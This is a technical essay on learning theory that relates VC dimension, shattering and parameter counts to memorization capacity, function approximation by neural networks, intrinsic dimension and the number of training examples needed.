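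Corfield and colleagues give an example in which somebody claims that a plane can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size. Suppose one woman measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man measures 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A second woman measuring 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm would refute the claim, because the three sets of measurements lie on a line with the man's in the middle. Four people whose measurements don't lie in one plane can never refute it. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper had in mind a scientist who looks for cases that could refute a claim, whereas statistical learning theory assumes a random sample.

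The VC dimension suits a third situation, in which a supporter of the theory picks the points. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) motivates the VC dimension with a model of this kind, in which a proponent presents experimental evidence for a theory to a sceptical user. If the proponent may choose which points to test, they can pick a sample as large as the theory's VC dimension on which the theory fits every possible outcome.

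Popper's parameter count does not match his own definition. He gave the theory that all planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, but no ellipse passes through three points on a line, so by the definition its dimension is 2. Corfield and colleagues argue that even if real measurements never lie exactly on a line, the dimension would be only 3, because some sets of four points don't fit any ellipse. For example, if one point is well inside the triangle formed by the other three, no ellipse passes through all four, and small measurement errors don't change this.

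The number 5 is correct for a more local property. If five points lie on an ellipse and each moves slightly in any direction, some ellipse still passes through all five. The parameter count is therefore the number of points that can vary freely near a well-chosen arrangement, much as in local shattering.

### Cover's count for linear classifiers

For half-spaces in R^d, points are in general position if no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on, up to no d + 1 on one hyperplane. Half-spaces shatter every set of d + 1 points in general position, so the only sets of that size they fail to shatter are those with such an alignment, which almost any small movement of the points removes.

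Thomas Cover found in 1965 how many labellings half-spaces produce on larger sets. Let n = d + 1 be the number of coefficients. On any m points in general position, the number of labellings is exactly

2·[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n − 1)].

For half-planes, this simplifies to m² − m + 2. That is their growth function, so every set of m points in general position reaches the maximum. Half-planes produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, whether the points form a convex quadrilateral or a triangle with a point inside it, although the two missing labellings differ between the two cases.

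The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point p in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some boundary that produces it passes through p, since we can then shift that boundary slightly to put p on either side. Forcing the boundary through p removes one free coefficient, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is the count for m points with n − 1 coefficients. The total for m + 1 points is therefore this number plus the count for m points with n coefficients, and Cover's formula solves this recursion.

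Dividing by 2^m gives the probability that a half-space can produce a random labelling, which equals the probability that m − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n − 1 heads. With m = 2n, there are 2n − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the probability is exactly 1/2. With 1,000 coefficients, a half-space can fit random labels on 1,900 points about 99% of the time, on 2,000 points half of the time, and on 2,100 points about 1.5% of the time. This is why people say that a linear classifier has a capacity of two random points per weight. That capacity is twice its VC dimension, because VC dimension requires the class to produce every labelling, not just a typical one.

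| Points | Labellings | Number of points for half-spaces with n coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One set of our choice | All | n |
| Every set | All | 2 |
| Every set in general position | All | n |
| Any set in general position | A random one, half of the time | 2n |

### Sontag's theorem

Asking for every set in general position to be shattered, rather than just one set, makes a large difference for neural networks but none for half-spaces. In *Mathematical Theory of Neural Networks*, Sontag and Sussmann (1997) recount that this came to light after a 1995 talk by Sontag on networks whose VC dimension grows with the square of the number of weights. Somebody asked whether the sets that such networks shatter might all be special in some way, and whether a linear bound might hold if the network had to shatter every set in general position, as in Cover's work.

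*Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) shows that, for certain classes defined by analytic functions with n parameters, there is a nonempty open set of samples of 2n + 2 points, none of which the class can shatter. Because the set is open, the class still cannot shatter such a sample after its points move slightly, so the failure does not depend on an exact arrangement of the points. A class of this kind that shatters every set of k points in general position therefore needs at least (k − 1)/2 parameters.

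Counting dimensions shows where 2n + 2 comes from. Suppose first that the inputs are real numbers, there is one parameter, and the class is definable in an o-minimal structure. Each classifier then changes its label at only finitely many places. We mark the point (p, q) in the plane whenever a single classifier changes its label at both p and q. Because there is one parameter and each classifier has finitely many such places, the marked points form only curves and isolated points, so some small square contains none of them. Its sides are two intervals, and no classifier changes its label inside both. To shatter four points, two in each interval, the class would need a classifier that gives different labels within each pair. That classifier would change its label inside both intervals, so the class cannot shatter any four points placed this way.

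With n parameters, we use n + 1 pairs of neighbouring points, or 2n + 2 points. The places where the labels change form a list of n + 1 numbers controlled by only n parameters, so again no choice of parameters produces the lists in some region. The argument also works for inputs in R^d. Each place then lies on a decision boundary of dimension d − 1, so the possible lists have dimension at most n + (n + 1)(d − 1), one less than the (n + 1)d dimensions available.

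For analytic functions, the label changes where the function is zero. But a threshold network's output can jump over zero, and a ReLU network's output can be zero over a whole region. Sontag proved a slightly weaker result for such piecewise analytic functions. The dimension count above still works for them if the class is definable, because it uses only the boundary between the two labels, which in a definable class always has a lower dimension than the input space.

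By this count, there are samples of only 3,776 points that Koiran and Sontag's network, with its 1,887 weights, cannot shatter.

For points in general position, a number of parameters linear in the number of points is also enough. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, credit Eric Baum with showing that about N/d threshold units in a single hidden layer can fit any labels on N points in general position in R^d. The construction divides the points with the rarer label, of which there are at most N/2, into groups of d. A hyperplane passes through each group and misses all the other points. Two units with parallel boundaries, one just on each side of the hyperplane, detect whether an input lies in the thin slab between them. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this takes at most 100 units and 10,201 parameters, while Sontag's theorem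 gives a minimum of 5,000 parameters.

### Why the theorem does not cover sine

The theorem does not apply to every analytic class. For a one-parameter class, it would imply that there is an open set of four-point samples, none of which the class can shatter. The sine waves sin(ax) have one parameter and are analytic in both a and x. There are samples of four points that they can't shatter, but every open set of four-point samples includes one that they can.

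Classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(ax) cannot shatter the set 1, 2, 3, 4, because no frequency a gives these points the labels +, +, −, +. Adding 2π to a doesn't change the labels of whole numbers, so we can take a between 0 and 2π. A plus at 1 puts a between 0 and π, and a plus at 2 then puts a below π/2. A minus at 3 requires 3a to be at least π, so a is at least π/3. Then 4a is between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the label at 4 must be a minus.

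This example refutes Corfield and colleagues' claim that sine classifiers shatter any finite set of distinct points on the line. They use sine waves to criticize Popper, who called sine oscillations simple without asking how many points it would take to falsify them. Four well-chosen points are enough to falsify these classifiers, so the one-parameter sine class has a dimension of at most 3 by Popper's definition, although its VC dimension is infinite.

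But sine waves do shatter almost every finite set. The points 1, 2, 3, 4 are related by equations with whole-number coefficients, such as 2·1 − 2 = 0. If no such equation relates the points x₁, …, x_m, then by a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, we can choose a so that the angles ax₁, …, ax_m, ignoring whole turns, are as close as we like to any list of angles. Taking a quarter turn for each plus and three quarters for each minus gives the sine the required signs. With probability 1, points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy no such equation. An arbitrarily small change can therefore turn 1, 2, 3, 4 into a set that sine waves shatter, though the frequency needed is usually enormous.

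The dimension count fails for sine because it relies on some small square in the plane containing no pair (p, q) for which a single classifier changes its label at both p and q. The label of sin(ax) changes at every multiple of π/a, so such a classifier exists whenever p/q is rational. These pairs form infinitely many lines through the origin, and every square in the plane meets some of them. Sontag's theorem therefore needs a condition that excludes unlimited oscillation, such as definability in an o-minimal structure.

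### Fitting every well-separated set

The samples used in the dimension count consist of pairs of neighbours with opposite labels, and the theorem lets the neighbours be arbitrarily close. Real data usually have a minimum distance between different points. For example, if every pixel of an image is a whole number from 0 to 255, any two different images differ by at least 1 in some pixel.

*Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020) introduced a condition of this kind to get around Sontag's result. The condition limits the ratio Δ between the largest and smallest distances among the N points. A sigmoid or ReLU network with three units per layer can then fit any labels on the points using on the order of N^(2/3) + log Δ parameters. By this result, 4.5 million parameters are enough to memorise the classes of 15.8 million bounding boxes in the image dataset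 Open Images V6, which has 600 classes.

Vardi and colleagues lowered the required number of parameters to √N, up to logarithmic factors. The points lie within distance r of the origin and at least δ apart, and the input dimension is at most of order √N. The network has 12 units per layer and works in three stages.

1. It projects the points onto a line, in a direction that keeps them all distinct, and stretches the line until neighbours are at least 2 apart. The positions are then numbers between 0 and R = 10rN²√(πd)/δ.

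2. It divides the points, in order, into about √(N log N) groups of √(N/log N) points each. Each group has two stored whole numbers. The digits of u list the rounded positions of the group's points, and the digits of w list their labels. For an input x, this stage passes on x and the u and w of its group.

3. It reads the positions out of u one after another by bit extraction and compares each with x. When one matches, it returns the corresponding label from w.

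A million points form about 4,460 groups of 224. If d is 10 and r is 1,000 times δ, each position takes 56 binary digits, so each u has about 12,500 digits. The shattering constructions for VC dimension don't have to store positions, because we choose their inputs to be whole numbers that already contain the address of the label. Here the points can be anywhere, so the network has to store their positions as well as their labels.

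A ReLU network with W weights has VC dimension at most of order W², so shattering even one set of N points takes at least on the order of √N weights. Vardi and colleagues point out that fitting every well-separated set of N points takes no more weights than shattering a single set, apart from logarithmic factors.

This is consistent with Sontag's minimum of (N − 1)/2 because the number of parameters in the construction also depends on δ. It grows in proportion to √(N/log N)·log R, and log R increases as the points get closer together. When log(1/δ) reaches the order of √(N log N), the construction needs on the order of N parameters. For 10,000 points, leaving out constant factors, this happens when two points are about 2^−365 apart. The samples that a network of this kind with far fewer than N/2 parameters cannot fit must therefore contain points that are extremely close together, relative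 to the spread of the whole set. Ordinary data contain no such points, because a standard 64-bit number has only 53 bits of precision.

Separating the points reduces the number of parameters needed only if the weights can store long numbers and the network can extract their bits. Separation makes little difference for threshold networks. *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) reports that Baum used Cover's formula to show that fitting N points in general position takes at least on the order of N/log N connections, however far apart the points are. For ReLU networks, Vardi and colleagues show that using only N^(1−ε) parameters, with ε between 0 and 1/2, requires weights of about N^ε bits each, or about N bits in total.

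With limited depth L, the construction needs about N/L parameters, which again matches the VC bound up to logarithmic factors. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives the trade-off between depth and width (the number of units per layer), exact up to logarithmic factors. Their product has to be about √N. Ignoring constants, a network for a million points could be 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, with about 100,000 weights, or 10 units wide and 100 layers deep, with about 10,000.

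*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) considers a stricter requirement, that networks give the correct label to a whole ball around each data point, as protection against small changes to the input. Let d be the input dimension and ρ the radius of the balls as a fraction of the largest radius that the separation allows. For ρ up to √(1 − 1/d), the network needs at least on the order of √(N/(1 − ρ²)) parameters. The proof shows that a network that can do this for every set of N balls can also shatter a set of about N/(1 − ρ²) points, and then applies the W² bound on VC dimension. At the largest ρ in this range, the lower bound is of order √(Nd), which in 100 dimensions is ten times the bound for single points.

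Transformers have a similar bound. In 2024, Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved that √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a transformer to memorise the next token after each of N sequences, and that this number depends little on the length of the sequences. The transformers in their proof are built by hand for the purpose, as are the networks in the ReLU results.

### Bits per parameter in trained language models

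Nobody has shown that ordinary training can find networks with so few parameters. Vardi and colleagues left the question open in 2021, and *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* still lists it as open in 2026. Existing guarantees for training are for networks whose parameter count grows roughly linearly with the number of points. For example, *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, can fit random labels on m random points of a sphere using a network with m parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

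Experiments on language models measure how much training stores in practice. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn independently at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Such data have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

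The measurement relies on compression. A standard coding method can use a model to write a sequence in about −log₂p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the sequence. When a trained model reduces a sequence from 704 bits to 100, it has stored 604 bits of information about it. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the training data and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity.

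The capacity was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in the table of capacities has 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more.

The results can also be compared with the theory, in which depth and precision both matter. The next table shows the measured capacity at each depth, averaged over four widths.

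| Layers | Bits per parameter, 16-bit training | Bits per parameter, 32-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 3.30 | 3.68 |

The largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with a given number of weights grows roughly in proportion to its depth, but in this experiment models with eight layers stored no more per parameter than models with one. Doubling the parameters' precision doubles the upper limit set by counting bits, yet it raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Trained models of this size therefore show no sign of the bit extraction that gives deep networks their largest VC dimensions. The experiment doesn't rule out bit extraction elsewhere, since it covers only one type of model and one training method.

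Other experiments also show a linear relationship, but with different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels, in 96 training runs on transformers of six widths. Capacity grew roughly linearly, at only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. Cover's result of two random points per weight gives a linear classifier two bits per parameter, since each label is one bit.

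*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished language model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. The highest measurement for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. It came from the largest dataset, of 6,400 sequences, so the true capacity may be higher.

The same experiments show how much a reading can depend on the method. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero, even though the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. The model had already been trained on real text, so encoding a random sequence with it initially took 1,068 bits, more than the 704 bits needed to write the tokens down directly. Training the adapter lowered this to about 840 bits, even for random sequences outside its training data. The method counts only reductions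 below 704 bits, and no sequence fell below that within 16,000 training steps.

The figure for facts is similar to the one for adapters. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when they learn invented facts, and Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its size. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

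For a given type of model and training, one can estimate how many parameters it takes to memorise a certain amount of random data, but the estimate doesn't apply to other set-ups. A million random bits would take about 285,000 parameters at the average rate Morris and colleagues measured with 16-bit training, and at least 1.2 million at the rate in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*.

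## How many parameters a target function needs

Unlike random labels, most functions people want to approximate have some regularity, such as similar outputs for nearby inputs. According to the need claim, a task that requires VC dimension N needs about N parameters.

To test this claim, we need a value for N, and we can't get one from a single target function because it has no VC dimension. We can get a useful N by requiring one architecture to approximate every function in a large class, with only the weights changing from target to target.

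### From bumps to a shattered set

Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) gives the standard argument for ReLU networks. In the version below, the network takes two inputs between 0 and 1. The targets are all functions with slope at most 1, meaning that their values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. Suppose one architecture can approximate every target to within 0.01 everywhere.

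1. Place a grid of 50 × 50 points on the square, so that neighbours are 1/49 apart. On each point put a cone with slope 1 and height 1/98, or about 0.0102. Neighbouring cones touch but do not overlap.
2. Let each cone point up or down. Each of the 2^2500 combinations is a function with slope at most 1, so it is one of the targets.
3. For each combination, some setting of the weights gives an error of at most 0.01. This is less than the height of a cone, so the network's output is positive at the centre of every upward cone and negative at the centre of every downward one.
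4. Use the sign of the output as a label. The network then shatters the 2,500 grid points, so its VC dimension is at least 2,500.
5. An upper bound on the VC dimension in terms of the number of weights W now gives a lower bound on W.

In general, the target function has d inputs and smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay below a fixed limit, and the allowed error is ε. A bump of width w can have a height of order w^s, so the number of grid points N is of order ε^(−d/s). With d = 2, s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives N = 10,000. The cones give a quarter of that because the formula ignores constants. The other figures here that start from N = 10,000 also ignore constants.

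Smoother targets need fewer points. Raising s to 2 lowers N from 10,000 to 100. More inputs increase N, which reaches 10^20 with ten inputs and s = 1.

The first four steps work for any model. Only the last step depends on the architecture, and it changes the answer enormously.

| Model | VC dimension is at most about | Fewest weights allowed when N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable coefficients of fixed functions | W | 10,000 |
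| Threshold network | W log W | 1,000 |
| ReLU network with 5 layers | WL log W | 250 |
| ReLU network of any depth | W² | 100 |
| Sigmoid network of any depth | W⁴ | 10 |
| Fixed-size universal approximator | no limit | no bound |

The last column gives minimums, and a network that small may not exist. Its existence is especially doubtful for sigmoid networks, because nobody knows whether their VC dimension can reach order W⁴. The argument gives no bound in the last row because none exists. With a suitable activation function, nine parameters are enough for two inputs.

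N depends on the whole class of targets, so it may have little to do with a particular target. For example, the function 0.3x + 0.2y has slope less than 1 and belongs to the class, but a linear unit with two weights computes it exactly.

The argument also requires the error to be small at every point. A network with a small average error could still be wrong at some of the cone centres. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) extends the bound to average errors, using the fact that if a ReLU network can compute a function, the same architecture can also compute shifted copies of it.

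If the wiring, like the weights, may change with the target, it can store information too. For functions of one variable with slope at most 1, *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* uses this to reduce the number of weights from order 1/ε to order 1/(ε log(1/ε)). The network first approximates the target by straight pieces on fairly long intervals. It also contains a small set of correction shapes, and the wiring connects each interval to the appropriate shape. With ε = 0.0001, there are 4,000 intervals and at most 243 shapes, which means many intervals share a shape.

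### Trading depth for weights

*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) showed how close real networks can come to these minimums. A shallow network can place a spike at each grid point, with a height equal to the target's value there. Each spike needs a small group of units, so the network has on the order of 10,000 weights for an error of 0.01. Of these weights, only the spike heights depend on the target.

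A very deep network can do the same with on the order of √N, or 100, weights by working on two scales.

1. It approximates the target with spikes on a coarse grid of 10 × 10 points, which leaves an error of order 0.1.
2. It divides the square into 100 patches and places a fine grid of about 100 points in each. At every fine grid point, the remaining error is rounded to a multiple of about 0.01. Neighbouring rounded values differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps, so one base-3 digit is enough to store each difference.
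3. A single weight holds all 100 digits for a patch. For a given input, the network finds the weight for the right patch and reads its digits one after another by bit extraction, which takes about 100 layers.

The network therefore stores about 10,000 digits in 100 weights. Cheng, Wang and Wang compare the two designs in bits. For a target of smoothness s, shallow networks usually have about ε^(−d/s) weights of order log(1/ε) bits each, while very deep ones have about ε^(−d/2s) weights of about ε^(−d/2s) bits each. The deep network has far fewer weights, but it reduces total memory only by a factor of about log(1/ε).

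Intermediate designs also exist. Yarotsky proved that the number of weights times the depth must be of order N, up to a logarithmic factor, and built networks that achieve this. For example, with 1,000 weights, about 10 layers are enough to reach an error of 0.01.

These figures show how the number of weights grows, not how many a real network would have. Yarotsky's very deep networks have 2d + 10 units per layer, or 14 for two inputs, so the connections between two adjacent layers, including biases, already make 210 weights. The figures are reliable only for comparing growth rates. Halving the error multiplies the number of weights by about four in a shallow network and by about two in a very deep one.

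For targets with more than one derivative, a logarithmic gap remained until October 2026. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that networks of width H and depth L can reach an error of order (H²L² log H)^(−s/d) for every smoothness s, even if no weight exceeds a fixed size. A fully connected network has about H²L weights, so H²L² is again the number of weights times the depth.

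Nagler's networks store Taylor coefficients, which describe the target's value and derivatives at each grid point. Storing every coefficient separately takes more digits as the grid gets finer, and this caused the gap. But the coefficients of a smooth function change regularly from one grid point to the next. By taking differences, then differences of those differences, and so on, Nagler reduces each coefficient to a single digit.

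A VC dimension argument shows that no network can improve on this rate, even with weights of unlimited size, as long as its depth is at most polynomial in its width. Whether large weights would help in much deeper networks is still an open question.

### Choosing the weights continuously

Depth no longer reduces the number of weights needed if the weights must depend continuously on the target. A 1989 theorem by Ronald DeVore and colleagues shows that any such model needs at least on the order of N weights.

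The cones give a short proof. Let each of the 2,500 cones have any height from −1/98 to 1/98. The combinations in which at least one cone has its full height, up or down, form the surface of a 2,500-dimensional cube. If we choose fewer than 2,500 weights for each combination, and the weights vary continuously with the heights, then by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem two opposite points of the surface get the same weights. Opposite points are a function and its negative, which differ by 2/98, or about 0.0204, at the centre of a full-height cone, so no single network output can be within 0.01 of both.

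This proof does not use VC dimension or any property of the model. It applies to sine waves and the fixed-size universal approximators, which the bump argument does not cover. The claim about how many parameters are needed is therefore true for these targets, up to a constant factor, if we also require the weights to vary continuously.

Yarotsky's very deep networks violate this condition because their construction rounds values of the target. A tiny change in the target can push a value across a rounding boundary and change a digit. If it is the first digit of a weight, that weight jumps by a sizeable fraction of its range. Yarotsky notes that approximation theorists often regard such jumps as a sign of an unreliable method. But Paul Kainen and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best possible weights generally depend discontinuously on the target, even in shallow networks.

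Some training methods satisfy the continuity condition. Suppose we train a network with a smooth activation function, such as tanh, by gradient descent, always using the same starting weights, inputs, step sizes and number of steps. Each step depends continuously on the target's values, so the final weights do too. By the argument above, a network trained this way needs at least 2,500 weights to reach an error of 0.01 on every target, however deep it is. The argument does not cover methods that use random starting weights or a stopping rule that depends on the target.

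### Counting chosen numbers and generated weights separately

In Yarotsky's very deep network, some weights store information about the target and the others read it out. Zhang counts the two kinds separately. Each target has its own M numbers, and an affine map, which takes weighted sums of these numbers and adds constants, generates all P weights of a ReLU network. The map and the architecture are the same for every target.

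The targets are functions on the d-dimensional cube whose values at two points differ by at most the distance to the power α, where α is at most 1. Zhang proved that the smallest possible worst-case error is of order

(P·min(M, P))^(−α/d).

For two inputs, α = 1 and an error of 0.01, the product of M and P must be about 10,000. We can choose M = 100 numbers and generate P = 100 weights from them, choose 10 and generate 1,000, or choose 4 and generate 2,500. Each chosen number stores a string of digits whose length is proportional to P, and a fixed network with depth proportional to P reads the digits. With M fixed at 4, the error still goes to zero as P grows.

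Once M exceeds P, choosing more numbers doesn't help, because they still generate only P weights. The error is then of order P^(−2α/d), the same as for Yarotsky's very deep networks.

Zhang's constants are far too large for the theorem to serve as a design rule. For two inputs, the theorem guarantees the rate only when P is at least 2.7 billion, though Zhang did not try to reduce the constants. The count M also excludes the P(M + 1) fixed entries of the affine map, which total 12,500 for 4 chosen numbers and 2,500 weights.

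To prove that no smaller error is possible, Zhang first bounds the pseudo-dimension. This is the VC dimension of the classifiers that take an input x and a level t and return 1 if the network's output at x is above t. Let U be the number of ReLUs, and let r be the number of independent directions in which the chosen numbers can move the weights, so r is at most M and at most P.

The proof adapts the argument behind the WU bound for ReLU networks. Here every weight is a linear function of r variables plus a constant, so once we know which ReLUs are on, the output is a polynomial in only r variables. So r replaces W, and the pseudo-dimension is at most 8r(U + 1).

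Each unit has its own bias, so U + 1 is at most P and the pseudo-dimension is at most 8P·min(M, P). By the bump argument, this upper bound implies a lower bound on the error.

The bound 8r(U + 1) also applies to networks that share weights. Convolutional networks, for example, reuse the same few numbers at every position of an image, so their weights are an affine function of those numbers. A network with 1,000 hidden ReLUs and a million connections that use only 50 different numbers has a VC dimension of at most 400,400. If the million weights were independent, the bound would be about 8 billion.

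Sharing therefore lowers the bound in proportion to the number of free parameters, but that number alone does not limit the VC dimension. Zhang's networks have only four chosen numbers, but they can approximate every target more closely as P grows, so by the bump argument they shatter more and more points.

Finite precision removes this freedom. If each of the M chosen numbers has b bits, the VC dimension is at most Mb, so Mb must be at least of order N, however large P is. With 64-bit numbers and N = 10,000, this means choosing at least 157 numbers for each target, ignoring constants.

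### What a measured intrinsic dimension counts

Researchers have also measured how few numbers they need to train in practice. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced a method of picking starting weights and a random M-dimensional subspace of the weight space, then training only the M coordinates within it. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest M that reaches a chosen fraction of the full model's performance. Zhang reports that hundreds or thousands of coordinates were sometimes enough for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights.

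Adapting a finished language model to a new task, called fine-tuning, can take even fewer parameters. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning often succeeds in a surprisingly small random subspace of the parameters. The same paper reports that Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks in 2026 by updating only 13 parameters.

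The 13 parameters are a count of M, not of everything the task needs, because the model still uses all its other weights to compute its answers. Those weights also contain whatever the model learned before fine-tuning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) accordingly defines the intrinsic dimension of a task "under a given model". It counts the trainable parameters of adapters instead of using random subspaces, because training in random subspaces works less well for large models.

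A small intrinsic dimension also doesn't contradict the bump argument, which is about approximating every target in a class. Thirteen parameters of 32 bits each give a class with VC dimension at most 416. That may be plenty for one task if the model is already close to solving it.

Geometry helps explain why a random subspace can be enough. Suppose the weights that solve a task form a flat set defined by k independent equations. However many weights there are in total, a random M-dimensional subspace through the starting point almost certainly meets this set if M is at least k, and almost certainly misses it if M is smaller. In three-dimensional space, for example, two equations define a line. A random plane through a given point meets that line, while a random line through the point misses it.

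Real tasks tolerate some error, which enlarges the set of solutions and makes it easier for a subspace to intersect it. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the remaining error when the loss (the quantity that training minimises) is shaped like a quadratic bowl. The error depends on how steeply the loss curves in each direction and how far the solution lies from the starting point in that direction. Two tasks with the same curvatures and the same total distance to the solution can therefore need subspaces of different dimensions, because the solution lies in a steeper direction in one of them.

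Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the starting point, and it is zero if the starting weights already solve the task. This fits a finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that larger pretrained models can need fewer coordinates. Intrinsic dimension also depends on the training method. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues found that the dimension at which training began to succeed changed with the protocol. Gressmann and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping the same random subspace throughout can hinder training, and that drawing a new one at every step works better. A measured value can therefore be higher than the smallest dimension that contains a solution.

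### Explicit functions and circuit size

We can also get N from a single explicit function, instead of a class of targets, by treating part of the function's input as parameters. Pascal Koiran did this in 1996 with the selection function, which takes n bits x and an address y and returns the y-th bit of x.

Musco (2017) gives the argument in *VC-Dimension Bounds for Neural Circuits*. It starts like the example of the transformer that looks up a bit by its position. Fixing x turns a network for the selection function into a classifier of addresses. Every labelling of the n addresses comes from some choice of x, so the class of these classifiers has VC dimension n.

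Fixing the bits of x only adds a constant to each unit's weighted sum, which has the same effect as setting the unit's bias. A network with m units therefore has at most m adjustable parameters in this class, even if it has many more weights. An upper bound on VC dimension then gives a lower bound on m. The table shows the results for about a million bits (n = 2^20), again ignoring constants.

| Units | VC dimension is at most about | Fewest units allowed when n = 2^20 | Known networks use about |
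|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | m log m | 65,536 | n |
| ReLU | m² | 1,024 | √n |
| Sigmoid, two layers | m log m | 65,536 | n |
| Sigmoid, any depth | m⁴ | 32 | √n |

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) introduced the result for two-layer sigmoid networks. The proof uses the fact that adjusting only the biases of such a network gives a much smaller VC dimension than adjusting all its weights. For sigmoid networks of any depth, Koiran's bound of order n^(1/4) is still the best known for this function. If the VC dimension of these networks were at most of order W², the bound would rise to order √n, matching the number of parameters in the known networks.

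The ReLU network again relies on bit extraction. Each of about 1,024 units packs 1,024 bits of x into the digits of one number, and the rest of the network finds the right digit. This requires weights as small as 2^−1024. If every weight and bias has only b bits, then by Musco's counting argument any network for this function needs at least on the order of n/(b + log n) units, whatever its activation function. For b = 64, that is about 12,500 units.

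These bounds are on the number of units, not weights. Bit extraction saves units here, but every network for the selection function still needs at least n weights, since each bit of x can affect the output and so needs at least one connection.

The VC dimension does not determine even the number of units a function needs. Another function takes two n-bit strings, x and y, and returns 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. Each fixed x gives a function of y, and these functions again form a class with VC dimension n, because there are only 2^n choices of x and they give every labelling of the n strings y that contain a single 1. ReLU networks can compute the selection function with about √n units, but *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* reports that they need at least on the order of n/log n units for this function. The paper also constructs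 a sigmoid network that computes it with about √(n log n) units. For n = 2^20, ignoring constants, that is about 4,600 sigmoid units, compared with at least 52,000 ReLUs.

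## Whether either number predicts how much data is needed

People often use the rule of thumb, as Ng does, to argue that the number of training examples should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The argument goes from the number of parameters to the VC dimension, then from the VC dimension to the amount of data. The second step relies on worst-case theorems, and large networks turn out to need far less data than these theorems require.

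### Sample-size bounds for one network

If a class contains a perfect classifier, a learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case, where d is the VC dimension, ε the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of exceeding it. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved this lower bound. The upper bound by Blumer and colleagues is larger by a factor of about ln(1/ε), which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed. Hanneke's learner takes a majority vote among many classifiers, so its result may lie outside the class. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), a learner that must return a member of the class can still need the extra factor. If no classifier in the class is perfect, choosing the one with the fewest training errors is optimal up to a constant factor.

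In the worst case, the VC dimension determines how much data a learner needs, and the number of parameters matters only through its effect on the VC dimension.

We can test this on a network from Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). It has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 600 ReLUs and about 471,000 parameters. They trained it on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and it misclassified 1.8% of new images.

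The best available upper bound on the network's VC dimension was 26 million. With that value, the formula by Blumer and colleagues, (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε), puts the number of images needed to guarantee an error of at most 1.8% at about 110 billion, two million times as many as the network had.

A sharper estimate of the VC dimension could not close the gap. Two ReLUs can imitate one threshold unit, so the 600 hidden units can imitate 300 threshold units. By Anthony and Bartlett's lower bound, the network therefore shatters some set of 784 × 300 + 1 = 235,201 black-and-white images. A task could draw images at random from this set, with each image's label fixed beforehand by a coin toss. Some setting of the weights labels every image correctly, but after 55,000 draws a learner has seen only about 21% of the set and can only guess on the rest, so its error averages about 40%. A guarantee that covers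 every distribution therefore cannot put the average error much below 40% with 55,000 examples.

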